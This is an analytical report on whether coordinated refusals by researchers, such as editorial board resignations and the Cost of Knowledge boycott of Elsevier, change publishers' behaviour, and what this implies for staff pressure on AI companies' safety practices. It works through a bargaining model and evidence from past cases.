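# Can researchers who refuse together change how AI companies behave?

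## How publishers and AI companies depend on researchers

In both scholarly publishing and AI development, researchers produce much of what is valuable, and someone else owns the result. A coordinated refusal is an agreement among researchers to withhold work, cooperation or data from an organisation until it changes something. Most past refusals have been in scholarly publishing, where researchers have refused to write for, review for, edit or subscribe to journals because they objected to high prices, falling standards or interference by the publisher. In *When Editors Revolt*, van Walsum, Matthias and colleagues count 39 cases between 1989 and 2025 in which a journal's editors resigned together and founded a competitor. More recently, researchers at companies that build advanced AI have turned to similar methods, including petitions, threats to quit and public resignations. Some of them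 want their employers to test new models more thoroughly or release them more slowly. Whether a refusal could achieve this is an open question, and the publishing disputes are the longest record of how such refusals turn out.

### How a journal works

An author sends a manuscript to a journal and is not paid for it. An editor, usually an academic, either rejects it at once or sends it to referees, other researchers in the field who assess it in written reports. The editor then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimate that of every 100 manuscripts, editors reject 45 without review and 25 after review, and journals publish 30.

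Journals almost never pay referees. Aczel and his co-authors estimated that referees wrote about 21.8 million reports in 2020 and, assuming six hours for each, spent about 130 million hours on them. At academic salaries, the share done by researchers in the United States was worth about $1.5 billion. These totals are rough because the count of reports depends on guesses about rejection rates, though the three chose cautious values throughout. Universities bear the cost because they pay the referees' salaries.

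Editors are paid somewhat better. Lee, Watt and colleagues (2021), in *Journal editors*, surveyed editors at leading medical journals. Of the 140 who completed the survey, 36% earned nothing from editing, and about two thirds, including those unpaid editors, earned $10,000 a year or less. Only 9% of the editors they approached replied, so these shares may be quite inaccurate. Pay is far higher at the few journals where editing is a full-time profession. The editor-in-chief of *Science* was paid $654,263 in 2023, according to *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* (2025).

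The publisher receives the income, which comes from several sources. In the oldest model, libraries pay for subscriptions and authors pay nothing. Other journals make every paper free to read and charge the author a fee, often several thousand dollars, which a university or research funder commonly covers. Hybrid journals sell subscriptions but also let authors pay to make individual papers free to read. A small but growing number of "diamond" journals charge neither readers nor authors and are funded by universities, societies or other sponsors.

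Spending on article fees at 14 publishers rose from $0.9 billion in 2019 to $3.7 billion in 2025, both in 2025 dollars, according to *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (Matthias, Schares and colleagues, 2026), which multiplied each journal's listed fee by the number of papers it published. The true figure would be lower after discounts and waivers, but higher if the sample included Taylor & Francis, one of the five biggest commercial publishers. The scientific and medical division of RELX, the company that owns Elsevier, made an operating profit of 38% of its revenue in 2025, according to *Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026). Every faculty member and graduate student interviewed for *Big Deal cancellations and scholarly publishing* (2026) thought the system absurd, and one complained that "society pays four times for our work".

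Competition does little to hold down journal prices, because each paper appears in only one journal and a library cannot buy it more cheaply elsewhere. Publishers strengthened their position with the "Big Deal", a single subscription to a large bundle of journals, which lowers the price per journal but makes it hard to drop any of them.

A journal's owner has legal control of it. The owner may be a learned society, a membership association for a discipline, that hires a publisher to produce the journal. The society then appoints the editor and can move the journal to another publisher. In other cases the publisher owns the journal and engages editors on fixed terms, often of three years, which it can decline to renew. It is also common for a society to treat a publisher's journal as its official one without owning it, as the Game Theory Society did with Elsevier's *Games and Economic Behavior*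 until October 2026. Cumming observes that in such cases the society's say over who becomes editor rests on custom, and the publisher can end it.

### Why researchers need the journal's name

If researchers do the work, they could in principle take it to a new journal, but their careers make this difficult. Hiring and promotion committees rarely read everything a candidate has written, and many judge the quality of the papers by the reputation of the journals.

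The best-known measure of a journal's standing is its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as the number of citations made in a given year to anything the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of research and review articles it published in those two years. A journal with 4,806 such citations and 1,015 such articles scores 4.7. The number is not quite an average per paper, because citations to editorials and letters are counted but the editorials and letters themselves are not.

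A new journal has no impact factor at first because it has no earlier papers to cite. If one started in 2024 and Clarivate accepted it for full coverage, it would get its first score in the 2026 release, based on a single year's articles. The lists of approved journals that business schools and economics departments use for hiring and pay change even more slowly, because their compilers revise them every few years and usually want to see a citation record. They also rate titles, as Cumming points out, so when the editors of a highly rated journal leave, the owner keeps the rating.

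McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019), in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure*, collected promotion rules from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. The impact factor or a close equivalent appeared in the rules of 40% of the research-intensive universities, and most of the universities that mentioned it approved of its use. Written rules probably understate the preference for famous journals, since a committee can favour them without a rule. Practice also varies around the world. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, studied 532 promotion policies from 121 countries and estimated that 62% include the number of publications as a criterion, while 43% include whether recognised databases index the journals.

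Prestige also depends partly on shared beliefs that no formula captures. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) asked 3,510 faculty members at American universities to choose between pairs of journals and other outlets. The impact factor predicted 64% of the choices, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. On average, 71% of an economist's own top five matched the field's top five, compared with 16% in computer science, where much AI research is done. Journals therefore have a much stronger influence on authors in some disciplines than in others.

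A publisher needs researchers as a body but is hardly affected by losing any one of them, because another referee or author is usually available. A young economist who gives up the top five journals on principle, however, may lose a permanent job over it. Researchers can reduce this imbalance by refusing together, if enough of them join.

### What a frontier developer needs

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. It trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, over an enormous body of examples until the model performs well. The company owns the weights and owns or rents the computers used for training.

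An AI company also needs people who know how to train AI models. Research staff choose the model's design and training data, run small experiments to decide which ideas are worth an expensive full-scale attempt, and work out what went wrong when one fails. Much of what they know is unpublished, and they take it with them when they change jobs. Other employees study what the finished model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives the people supervising it. A company could train and sell a model without this second group, which affects what each group could gain by refusing.

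Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a developer's models or examine its practices. They bring expertise, and governments and customers find their judgement more credible than a company's praise of its own product. But they can examine only what the company lets them see, so they depend on the company too.

Developers also use academic research. University groups publish training methods, ways of looking inside models and many of the standard tests companies use to compare their products. Anyone can read this work and researchers cannot withdraw it, so they can withhold only what they have not yet published. The remaining input is data, which includes text from books, websites and scientific papers, scientific measurements, and questions and answers that specialists write for pay. Scientists do not always control their own contribution, since authors who sign over a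 paper's copyright leave the publisher to decide whether to license the text.

Cumming's analysis of journals rests on the difference between the title, which an owner can hold, and the abilities of people, who can leave. The same difference exists at AI companies, but some of the circumstances that affect a refusal are not the same. Editors mostly have a salary from somewhere else, whereas a company researcher who quits gives up their main income and perhaps shares in the firm. A journal without editors, referees and authors would have nothing to print in its next issue, but a company that lost all its researchers could keep selling the model it had already trained, and would suffer only as competitors released better ones. In researchers' favour, their skills are scarce and rivals are keen to hire them. In November 2023, during a dispute over who should run OpenAI, some 600 of its roughly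 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them.

The word "safety" covers a great deal in discussions of AI. The safety practices at issue here are these:

- testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release;
- adopting and keeping to a safety framework, which is a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them;
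- giving outside evaluators enough access to form their own view;
- delaying a release, or stopping the development of a model, because of what the tests have found.

Disputes over military contracts, copyright or the choice of chief executive can show how much pressure staff can exert, but a concession in one of them does not change a company's safety practices.

### Exit, voice and the forms of refusal

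In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty, in his account, keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to work. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could plausibly leave, but those who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its most determined critics. This matters for AI safety because if the employees most worried about a company's conduct resign one at a time, the remaining staff are less likely to object to the next decision.

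Cumming describes an editorial board's threat to resign as voice, and resigning to found a new journal as the strongest form of exit. A petition without a threat is voice alone. Most coordinated refusals combine voice and exit, and they differ in who refuses and in what the target could lose.

| Form of refusal | What people do | What the target stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott pledge | Individuals promise in public to withhold their work, with nothing but reputation to hold them to it | Papers, referee reports, editors' time |
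| Conditional pledge | Individuals make a promise that binds only once a stated number of others have made it | The same, but from a large group at once |
| Mass resignation | Most or all of a journal's editors, or a large part of a staff, leave at once in a dispute | The people who run the journal or build the product |
| Cancellation | A university or a group of libraries stops subscribing | Revenue |
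| Refusal of employment | Researchers turn down jobs at a company or leave the ones they have | Skilled staff and recruits |
| Refusal of collaboration | Outside researchers decline joint projects, funding or evaluation work | Expertise and credibility |
| Refusal of data | Researchers or institutions withhold data and text | Material for training and testing |

Editors who resign together sometimes start a successor journal, which van Walsum and colleagues call a "breakaway". The owner usually keeps the old journal going with new editors, and it is then called an abandoned title or a "zombie". Many boards resign without starting a new journal. Retraction Watch, a news site that reports on withdrawn papers and disputes in publishing, keeps a list of mass resignations since 2015, which had 57 entries by October 2026.

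### What counts as success

In this report, a refusal succeeds only if its target did something it would not otherwise have done. Thousands of signatures or wide press coverage are not enough. A thriving successor journal may be a good outcome for its editors and readers, but if the old publisher carries on as before, the refusal has given researchers an alternative without changing the publisher's conduct. The same would be true of researchers who left an AI company over safety and started a more careful one, unless the old company changed its practices in response.

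The most visible sign of success is a reversal, in which the owner withdraws or materially changes the disputed decision, but the refusal may not have caused it. After members of its editorial board resigned in 2017, *Third World Quarterly* withdrew the essay they had objected to. Cumming records this as a reversal, but the stated reason for the withdrawal was threats to the editor. Lists of resignations probably also miss some successes, because an owner that expects trouble may drop a plan before anyone resigns.

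It is harder to tell whether a refusal changed the behavior of an AI company than of a publisher, because AI companies make so many decisions in private. A company might publish a new safety framework a month after a staff petition but have drafted it long before. A postponed release is hard to detect if nobody outside the company knew the original date. The order of events can help, and so can internal documents if they become public. It also helps to compare the company with rivals that faced no refusal. If they adopted the same practice at about the same time, the petition probably had little to do with the change.

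## When a threat to leave changes an owner's decision

An owner has reason to drop a disputed decision if it expects researchers to leave in response and expects to lose more from their departure than it would gain from the decision. Cumming, a finance professor who has edited several journals, built a small bargaining model of this situation. In the model, a journal's owner wants to replace the editor to pursue some policy, such as publishing more papers, and the editorial board objects.

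### How the model works

The owner announces a change, and the board may protest. The owner then either withdraws the change or goes ahead with it. If the owner goes ahead, the board either stays or leaves to start a successor journal.

If the owner backs down, nothing changes and both sides get zero. If the owner goes ahead and the board stays, the owner gains G and the board loses C, perhaps because its members are now associated with weaker papers.

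If the board leaves, it must spend money and effort F on starting again, which includes finding a publisher, raising money, getting databases to cover the new journal and persuading enough members to move at the same time. It takes with it a share θ (theta, between 0 and 1) of the old journal's reputation, R. Each unit of reputation is worth m to the owner and w to the board, so the owner loses L = θmR and ends up with G − L, while the board ends up with θwR − F.

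The owner can predict what the board will do by comparing the board's two possible results. Leaving is better than staying if

θwR − F > −C, or equivalently F < θwR + C.

Cumming writes F* for the right-hand side of the second inequality, which is the most the board would pay to start again rather than put up with the policy. When F is below F*, the threat to leave is credible because the board would be better off carrying it out than dropping it.

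The owner then compares its gain from the policy (G) with its loss if the board leaves (L), and withdraws the policy if G < L. Protest works only if this condition holds and the board would actually leave. An owner with a great deal to lose can still ignore a board that has nowhere to go.

Suppose, using invented numbers, R = 100, m = 1, w = 0.5, θ = 0.6, F = 35 and C = 10. If the board left, it would gain 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 in reputation and lose 35, ending at −5. That is better than the −10 it would get by staying, so it would leave. The owner would then lose 0.6 × 1 × 100 = 60.

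| Invented case | Board if it stays | Board if it leaves | Owner if the board leaves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 40, F = 35 | −10 | −5 | −20 | The owner withdraws |
| G = 80, F = 35 | −10 | −5 | +20 | The owner goes ahead and the board leaves |
| G = 40, F = 45 | −10 | −15 | −20 | The owner goes ahead and the board stays |

In the last case, raising the cost of starting again from 35 to 45 makes the threat no longer credible. The owner would still be badly hurt if the board left, but it knows that leaving would hurt the board more than staying would.

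The share θ affects both what the board gains by leaving and what the owner loses. If θ fell to 0.3 in the first case, the board would no longer want to leave, and an owner gaining 40 would lose only 30 if the board left anyway. A scholarly society can raise θ by moving its official backing to the new journal, and a non-profit publisher willing to host the journal lowers F. Contracts can raise F. After the European Economic Association broke with Elsevier's *European Economic Review* and founded its own journal in 2003, two of the old journal's editors had to wait for non-compete clauses to expire before they could join it.

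A larger C also makes a threat more credible, so boards have more power against policies they find intolerable than against those they merely dislike. An owner could use this by making a change in several small steps, none bad enough to leave over. For the same reason, a gradual weakening of safety testing at an AI company might be harder to resist than a sudden one.

### When the owner misjudges the board

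If the owner knew all these numbers, a resignation would never surprise it. It would drop any policy it valued less than keeping the board, so boards would resign only when the owner had already decided that the policy was worth losing them.

Owners do not have this information. F is especially hard to judge from outside, since a publisher may not know whether a society has privately agreed to back a new journal. The board can say that it is ready to leave, but a board with nowhere to go would say the same thing, so the owner learns little from the statement alone. The owner has to estimate the probability p that the board will leave, and it goes ahead when G is at least p × L.

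With G = 40 and L = 60, the owner goes ahead unless it thinks the chance of losing the board is more than two in three. Suppose it puts the chance at one half, but F = 35 and the board is ready to leave. The expected loss is 30, which is less than G, so the owner proceeds, the board leaves, and the owner ends up 20 worse off than if it had withdrawn.

A board can make its threat more believable by publicly pledging to resign. Cumming supposes that members who break the pledge lose credibility worth d to them, so they will leave if F is below F* + d. In the case where F is 45 and F* is 40, a d above 5 restores the threat. An owner with G = 40 would now withdraw, but one with G = 80 would still go ahead, and the board would have to choose between an exit it did not want and the embarrassment of staying. Pledging therefore helps boards that are almost willing to leave, but not those whose members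 would rather break their word than leave.

The owner may also change its mind after people resign, because starting a successor takes time and some of the departing editors might still come back. Let ρ (rho) be the share of the loss L that the owner could still recover by giving way, and K the cost of giving way, including any commitments to new editors and the encouragement it would give to boards at its other journals. The owner gives way if ρL > G + K, where G is its gain from the policy. With L = 60 and K = 5, an owner that gains 40 would need to recover more than 75% of the loss, while one that gains 10 would need to recover more than 25%.

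Cumming concludes that reversals after a resignation should be rare and limited to disputes in which the owner has little to gain, such as an argument over a single paper. He expects none where the owner has installed a new editor to carry out a policy, because the owner then gains too much from the policy.

### Reversals in 57 mass resignations

To test this, Cumming coded all 57 entries on the Retraction Watch list. The owner reversed its decision after the resignations in only three of them, and all three disputes were about individual papers. In 19 of the 57, the owner had removed an editor, declined to renew one, or appointed a replacement against the board's wishes, and it did not back down in any of these.

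This fits the prediction, but the numbers are small. Owners reversed their decisions in 0 of 19 disputes over editors and 3 of 38 others, and a difference that large would arise by chance about half the time. Even if owners gave way in one in ten disputes over editors, there would be no reversals in 19 disputes about one time in seven. Cumming also codes the outcome as "unclear" for one of the 19, the *Journal of Biogeography*, and for three disputes outside the 19.

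Resignations clearly contributed to only one of the three reversals, at Springer Nature's *Scientific Reports*. A Johns Hopkins researcher, Michael Beer, accused a 2016 paper of copying his earlier work, and the journal corrected the paper but did not retract it. According to Retraction Watch's *Over a dozen editorial board members resigned* (2018), nearly two dozen Hopkins researchers on the board threatened to resign unless the paper was retracted. The journal stood by its decision, and many of them left. The Scientist's *Mass Resignation from Scientific Reports's Editorial Board* put the number at nearly 20 in November 2017. The journal promised a review by a committee of senior editors only after these resignations. In March 2018 it retracted the paper and admitted that its correction had been inadequate.

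The publisher of *Third World Quarterly* held out against much more pressure. Fifteen board members resigned over an essay that called for a return to colonialism, more than 10,000 people signed a petition against it, and its author asked to withdraw it (Retraction Watch, *"Credible threats of personal violence" against editor prompt withdrawal of colonialism paper*, 2017). The publisher replied that it could not withdraw a peer-reviewed article without proper grounds. It later withdrew the essay, citing threats to the editor. At *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, a Wiley journal, the retractions came more than two years after the editors left, so it is also doubtful that their departure caused the retractions.

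The three cases fit the model poorly because none of the boards founded a successor, and in the model an owner loses reputation only when a departing board takes it to a new journal. The editors who left *Scientific Reports* took little or nothing to a competitor, but they drew public attention to a plagiarism complaint that the journal had handled badly. An owner can evidently lose reputation without anyone else gaining it. This could matter at an AI company too, since employees who resign over safety may embarrass it even if they never join a rival.

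### The European Law Journal

Cumming relies on one documented case, the *European Law Journal*, to show that owners do yield before anyone resigns. In 2018 Wiley, which owned the journal, tried to appoint new editors-in-chief without consulting the journal's two boards. After protests, it agreed to an open competition run by a committee of board representatives, with the final choice requiring the consent of both the committee and Wiley. Cumming writes that Wiley gave way before the board resigned, which it did only in 2020, in a dispute over a new contract.

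Joana Mendes and Harm Schepel, who became editors-in-chief through the new procedure, gave a different account of 2018 in Verfassungsblog's *What a Journal Makes* (2020): "The new editors withdrew, and the Boards resigned in protest. Wiley finally relented". On this account the boards resigned twice, and the first resignation succeeded. Cumming's source, Retraction Watch's *Entire board of law journal resigns in a small act of resistance* (2020), quotes the same passage. De Búrca and Weiler (2020), in *Wiley and the European Law Journal*, do not mention a resignation in 2018, only a crisis that ended in an "amicable solution". But both had sat on the advisory board, and they reprinted the editors' statement in full. Schepel had been with the journal for 15 years, so he was in a position to know.

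If the editors are right, this case contradicts the rule it was supposed to illustrate, because after the board had resigned, the owner reversed a decision about who should edit the journal. The Retraction Watch list has only a 2020 entry for the journal, so its 57 disputes don't include this earlier one. Adding it would give one reversal in 20 disputes over editors (5%) and three in 38 other disputes (8%), which is no evidence of a difference in how often owners reverse their decisions.

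This case fits the underlying model better than the rule. Wiley's chosen candidates withdrew before it conceded, so conceding broke no commitments to them. Schepel told Times Higher Education (*Mass resignations at Wiley journal over academic independence*, 2020) that the candidates were "wonderful" and that the dispute was about who had the right to appoint them. By conceding, Wiley lost some control over one appointment and kept its whole board, because nobody had yet started a rival journal. In the model's terms, G and K were small and ρ was close to 1. If that explanation is right, researchers lose their influence when they have settled somewhere else, which may be some time after they resign.

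Giving an owner time to reconsider does not always help. The editors of *Games and Economic Behavior* gave Elsevier three months' notice in the summer of 2026. By October Elsevier had not reconsidered, and the Game Theory Society had decided to end its association with the journal.

Wiley's concession did not last. The boards understood the 2018 procedure as the model for future appointments, and in the negotiations before the 2020 resignations they asked Wiley to write it into the editors' new contract. According to de Búrca and Weiler, Wiley rejected a compromise proposal outright and insisted on its right to hire and fire editors as it wished. They add that the journal brought in hundreds of thousands of euros a year and that Wiley valued it in the millions. In January 2020 all 20 members of the two boards and both editors-in-chief, counted together, resigned. Wiley said that it was looking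 for a new editorial team, which would set editorial policy and appoint a new board.

The same boards won a decision from Wiley in 2018 but failed to win a rule in 2020. A rule would have bound Wiley in every later appointment, and perhaps led boards at its other journals to ask for the same, so Wiley would have given up much more by agreeing to it. Many demands about AI safety are for rules of this kind. Staff who persuade a company to delay one release have won something like the 2018 concession, and the company could go back to its old practice with the next model.

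The departing editors did get their clause from another publisher, Cambridge University Press. Their successor journal, *European Law Open*, appeared in 2022 under a contract that requires mutual consent to the appointment of editors. In the opening editorial, *Introducing European Law Open*, Ashiagbor, Bartl and colleagues (2022) admit that a journal with no impact factor is a problem for younger scholars on insecure contracts, and they expect to need a few years to earn one. F stands for these disadvantages. Wiley kept the old title and the right to appoint its editors.

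### Threats that leave no record

One apparent success became public only because the losing author, the mathematician Theodore Hill, wrote about it. In an account quoted by Retraction Watch (2018), Hill says that a journal dropped his article on a controversial topic, and that its founder told him half the board would resign and harass the journal until it died unless the article was removed. Hill is not a neutral witness, and the threat went beyond resignation. The case still has the features the model requires, because the founder had spent 25 years on the journal and stood to gain little from keeping one paper. The reinstatement of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, days after most of the staff threatened to leave, is a much better documented case outside publishing.

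Nobody knows how many threats to resign owners have given in to, or how many they have ignored without anyone leaving, so we can't say how often a threat works. The 57 episodes show only how owners behave once a dispute has reached the point of resignation. Even that record is incomplete, because Retraction Watch started its list in 2023 and depends on press coverage. The list has 39 entries from 2023 onwards and only 18 from the eight years before. It omits the 2018 resignations at the *European Law Journal*, which suggests that other early cases are missing too.

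Cumming has one test that avoids this problem by looking at which editors an owner chose to leave in place. He reports being told in 2014 that Elsevier limited chief editors to ten years, though he knows of no published policy setting that limit. If owners fear strong boards, we would expect them to apply such a limit mainly where the board is weak. He found 26 chief editors of Elsevier journals in economics, finance and accounting who had served at least ten years at some point between 2010 and 2015, and only eight of them left in that period. If Elsevier had enforced the limit even half the time, the chance of so few departures would have been about 4%.

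None of the five editors at journals with the top grade in a widely used ranking left, compared with seven of the 16 at lower-graded journals. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Most of the departures have no recorded reason, and some of those editors may just have wanted to stop.

The only departure known to be a refusal to renew was at *Finance Research Letters*, a young journal with no rating, no society behind it and the lowest estimated revenue of the Elsevier finance journals in the comparison. The board learned of the change in November 2014, after Elsevier had already appointed the new editors. Several members resigned within days, but they had no organisation to host a successor and did not start one. The journal's output then rose almost fourfold relative to comparable journals, though growth had begun in the old editor's last year, so the change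 of editor may not have caused all of it. Even so, Elsevier pursued its policy in those years without any visible harm from the resignations. The evidence cannot show whether Elsevier was willing to act because the board was weak or because the journal was small and had a lot of room to grow.

Cumming was one of the three editors Elsevier appointed to take over that journal, and he discloses a separate dispute with the company. These conflicts matter most for the evidence on tenure and *Finance Research Letters*, which is about Elsevier and relies partly on what he saw and heard as a participant. They matter less for the count of reversals, because only four of the 19 disputes over editors were at Elsevier journals.

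The coding also has weaknesses. Public sources document who owned the journal in only 35 of the 57 episodes. Cumming inferred ownership in the rest, usually from who had acted. This affects his estimates of which boards found a successor more than his estimates of when reversals happen. He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft his mathematical model and its proofs and to make a first pass at the codes, then reviewed the results. Readers can check the algebra, but he has not yet posted the full dataset with the sources for each code.

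## Individual pledges and why they weaken

A boycott pledge depends on thousands of people who mostly never meet, unlike the members of an editorial board, who number at most a few dozen and can talk to one another before they resign. Each signer decides alone, one paper at a time, whether to keep the pledge. The best-known boycott pledge, the Cost of Knowledge, won concessions from Elsevier within weeks, but a sizeable share of its signers later published with the company again.

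### The Cost of Knowledge

On 21 January 2012 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, published a blog post called *Elsevier — my part in its downfall*. He objected to Elsevier's prices, its bundling of journals, its readiness to cut off libraries that bargained hard, and its lobbying against open access. He had quietly avoided submitting to its journals for years, but he wrote that refusing to referee was more awkward because it felt like criticising the editor, who was often someone he knew. He now pledged to do neither, and made the pledge public because refusing would become more acceptable as more people did it. He also suggested that somebody set up a website for others to sign.

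Tyler Neylon, a graduate student at New York University, built a pledge site within days. Signers could promise not to publish in Elsevier journals, not to referee for them, not to do editorial work for them, or any combination of these. Baez (2012), in *Banning Elsevier*, counted 402 signers on 26 January. Physics Today's *Researchers boycott Elsevier* (2012) reported about 2,400 five days later, and BMJ's *“Academic spring” sees widening boycott of Elsevier* (2012) reported 7,380 on 27 February. Only about a fifth of the early signers were mathematicians.

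Some of the three promises are much harder to keep than others. Refusing to referee saves a researcher time, while refusing to publish can damage a career. The psychologist Alex Holcombe said in The Conversation's *Push to block free access to academic research falters in the US* that he would stop refereeing and editing for Elsevier but could not entirely stop publishing with it.

The signers agreed much less about what they wanted. In a statement reproduced in Baez's *The Cost of Knowledge* (2012), 34 mathematicians explained that some signers hoped to abolish journals, others wanted open access, and others wanted learned societies and university presses to replace commercial publishers. According to CAUT, the Canadian association of university teachers, signers promised to stay away from Elsevier "unless they radically change how they operate". The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mysteries of the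 Elsevier Boycott* (2012) asked how large a price cut, or what other change, would end the boycott. Gowers did not expect the company to reform. In *Occupy publishing* (2012), he wrote that the boycott was aimed at other mathematicians, who he hoped would think twice before submitting to Elsevier and would set up cheaper journals.

Elsevier could not end the boycott by withdrawing one policy, as the owner in Cumming's model can, because the dispute was not over a single policy. Any concession was likely to satisfy some signers but not others.

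### What Elsevier changed

The Research Works Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in December 2011, would have stopped federal agencies from requiring free public access to papers on research they had funded. Elsevier supported the bill until 27 February 2012, when it withdrew its support but said it would continue to oppose government mandates. *Elsevier Withdraws Support For the Research Works Act* (Price, 2012) reprinted its statement. The bill's two sponsors abandoned it a few hours after Elsevier's withdrawal.

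The boycott probably hastened Elsevier's retreat from the bill, but the bill was already in trouble and the boycott is unlikely to have killed it alone. *Legislation to Bar Public-Access Requirement on Federal Research Is Dead* (Howard, 2012) reports that Elsevier said it was responding to scholars who still worked with it. But editors and authors who complained in February 2012 did so in the middle of the boycott, so it is hard to treat their complaints as separate from it. Knowledgespeak, a trade digest, reported that more than 90 universities and patient groups had also written to the responsible committee to oppose the bill. Henry Cohn, one of the 34 mathematicians, told Inside Higher Ed that the bill was unlikely to pass anyway and that Elsevier's move was mainly public relations.

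The evidence is better for the changes Elsevier made in mathematics. On the same day, two of its vice presidents wrote to mathematicians promising to cut the price of core mathematics journals to $11 an article or less. Elsevier also opened the archives of 14 of these journals back to 1995, except for the most recent four years. *Mathematicians Take a Stand* (Arnold and Cohn, 2012) reported that after boycotters complained, Elsevier let authors post accepted manuscripts on arXiv, the server where mathematicians share their papers. Late in 2012 it opened the archives of all its primary mathematics journals back to the first issue. The Aperiodical's *Elsevier has made lots more maths articles free to access* quoted Baez on why only mathematics had benefited: "Because we're the ones who are making the most noise!"

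Elsevier said in its letter that some of the changes had been in preparation for longer. Still, it made them for the one discipline that had organised against it, which suggests that the boycott was the main reason. The archives have stayed open, and Elsevier's page *Free access to archived articles of primary mathematics journals* lists 200,000 articles. A committee of the International Mathematical Union (IMU, 2024) proposed that every mathematics journal make its articles free within five years, a standard that these Elsevier journals already met.

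Opening the archives also cost Elsevier little. Libraries subscribe mainly for new papers, and Arnold and Cohn noted that the American Mathematical Society had kept its journals profitable while freeing papers after five years. Elsevier gave up much less on prices. The Aperiodical calculated that the combined list price of its mathematics journals fell by just over 5% for 2013, and few libraries paid list prices. In the letter announcing the new prices, Elsevier did not say that it had reached its $11 target. Arnold and Cohn wrote that even at that target, its journals would have cost about twice as much as comparable ones from non-profit publishers.

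Elsevier did not give up bundling, the issue that mattered most to Gowers. In *Elsevier's recent update to its letter to the mathematical community* (2012), he argued that bundles also hurt other publishers. A library that is short of money usually cancels small independent journals because it cannot trim the bundle, and a new journal has trouble finding subscribers even if it is better. Elsevier now offered a smaller collection of 15 to 20 mathematics journals, but a library that bought it still could not drop any title from it.

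Bundling also protects a publisher from a boycott. Gowers pointed out in his first post that if mathematicians ruined Elsevier's mathematics journals by withdrawing from them, the company could still sell them in a package with important journals in physics, chemistry and biology. Signers could withhold papers, but the revenue came from libraries, which could not respond to the loss of those papers. Elsevier's profit margin was 36% in 2010, according to Arnold and Cohn, and 39% in 2013, according to SPARC's *Next steps in the Open Access battle* (2014). By April 2014, individual editors had resigned but no Elsevier board had resigned as a group since the boycott began, according to Gowers's *Elsevier journals* (2014). The board of *Lingua* did so in 2015. Gowers had meanwhile turned to freedom of information requests to find out what universities were paying.

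Recruitment also slowed. Shieber (2012), in *Have scientists lost interest again?*, recorded the number of signers every day from 11 February. Sign-ups fell from several hundred a day at first to about a hundred a day by mid-February, and fell further in the weeks after Elsevier's concessions. He could not tell whether the concessions had caused the fall or interest was running out anyway. Sign-ups jumped again around the time of widely read articles on Slashdot and in the Guardian, and the total passed 10,000 on 23 April. It reached nearly 16,000 by 2016 and about 21,000 by August 2025, so the first three months brought in almost half of the signatures.

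### How many signers kept their promise

Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, personal websites and similar sources for later papers by researchers who had signed a pledge not to publish with Elsevier. Their study, *On the Cost of Knowledge*, covered about 500 signers in chemistry and about 500 in psychology.

Of the signers in the sample, 21% could not be identified, and no publications since signing could be found for another 19%. A further 23% had published in an Elsevier journal, and 37% had published only elsewhere. Among signers who had published, therefore, 38% broke the promise (23 / (23 + 37)). Of all the chemists in the sample, 29% had published with Elsevier, compared with 17% of the psychologists.

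Heyman and colleagues warn that the 38% figure probably makes the signers look worse than they were. Many of them may not have chosen the journal. The first and last authors usually run the project in both subjects, and the signers were in the middle of the author list in 65% of cases in chemistry and 46% in psychology. If we apply those shares to the people who broke the pledge, we can roughly estimate that 10% of the chemists and 9% of the psychologists published with Elsevier when they probably had a say in it. This suggests that chemists may have broken the pledge more often mainly because they work in larger teams. Some signers may also not have known that Elsevier owned a journal such as *Cell*, and others may have thought that the pledge did not cover its open-access journals.

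Other features of the study, however, probably led it to undercount broken pledges. It covered at most four years and counted only accepted papers, so it missed those that Elsevier journals had rejected or were still reviewing. When the dates were unclear, Heyman and colleagues gave the signer the benefit of the doubt.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the pledge changed anyone's behavior. If Elsevier published a quarter of the papers in a field, a researcher who paid no attention to publishers and wrote eight papers in four years would have about a 10% chance (0.75 to the eighth power) of publishing none of them with Elsevier. Against that hypothetical baseline, the 62% of publishing signers who stayed away would be impressive, but some of them, like Gowers, had probably been avoiding Elsevier before they signed.

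The signers who stayed away from Elsevier were few, even if all of them did so because of the pledge. Heyman and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 signers across all subjects were clearly boycotting Elsevier by publishing elsewhere, which they called "a drop in the ocean". They doubted the boycott would achieve more unless universities or funders joined in, as Dutch universities had done in their own dispute with Elsevier.

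### Free riding

A free rider benefits from a joint effort without contributing to it. Heyman and colleagues thought that signers were tempted to free ride by continuing to publish in Elsevier's prestigious journals to help their own careers, while hoping that everyone else would stop and force the company to change.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 researchers sign the pledge, and that each loses 1 unit of career advantage by keeping it but would gain 5 if the publisher reformed. Suppose each person who keeps the pledge raises the chance of reform by one in 10,000. If everyone keeps it, reform is certain and each ends up 4 ahead. But someone who breaks it avoids losing 1 and gives up only 5/10,000, or 0.0005, in expected benefit from reform. Each signer is therefore better off breaking the pledge whatever the others do, and if they all break it, nobody gains anything.

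LSE's *Female researchers are less influenced by journal prestige* (2023) describes the same conflict between what is good for a discipline and what is good for an academic's record. It reports that after German institutions lost access to Elsevier's journals, women were more likely than men to stop publishing in them. People evidently differ in how much they weigh the effect on their own careers, so some will keep a pledge even when breaking it would benefit them.

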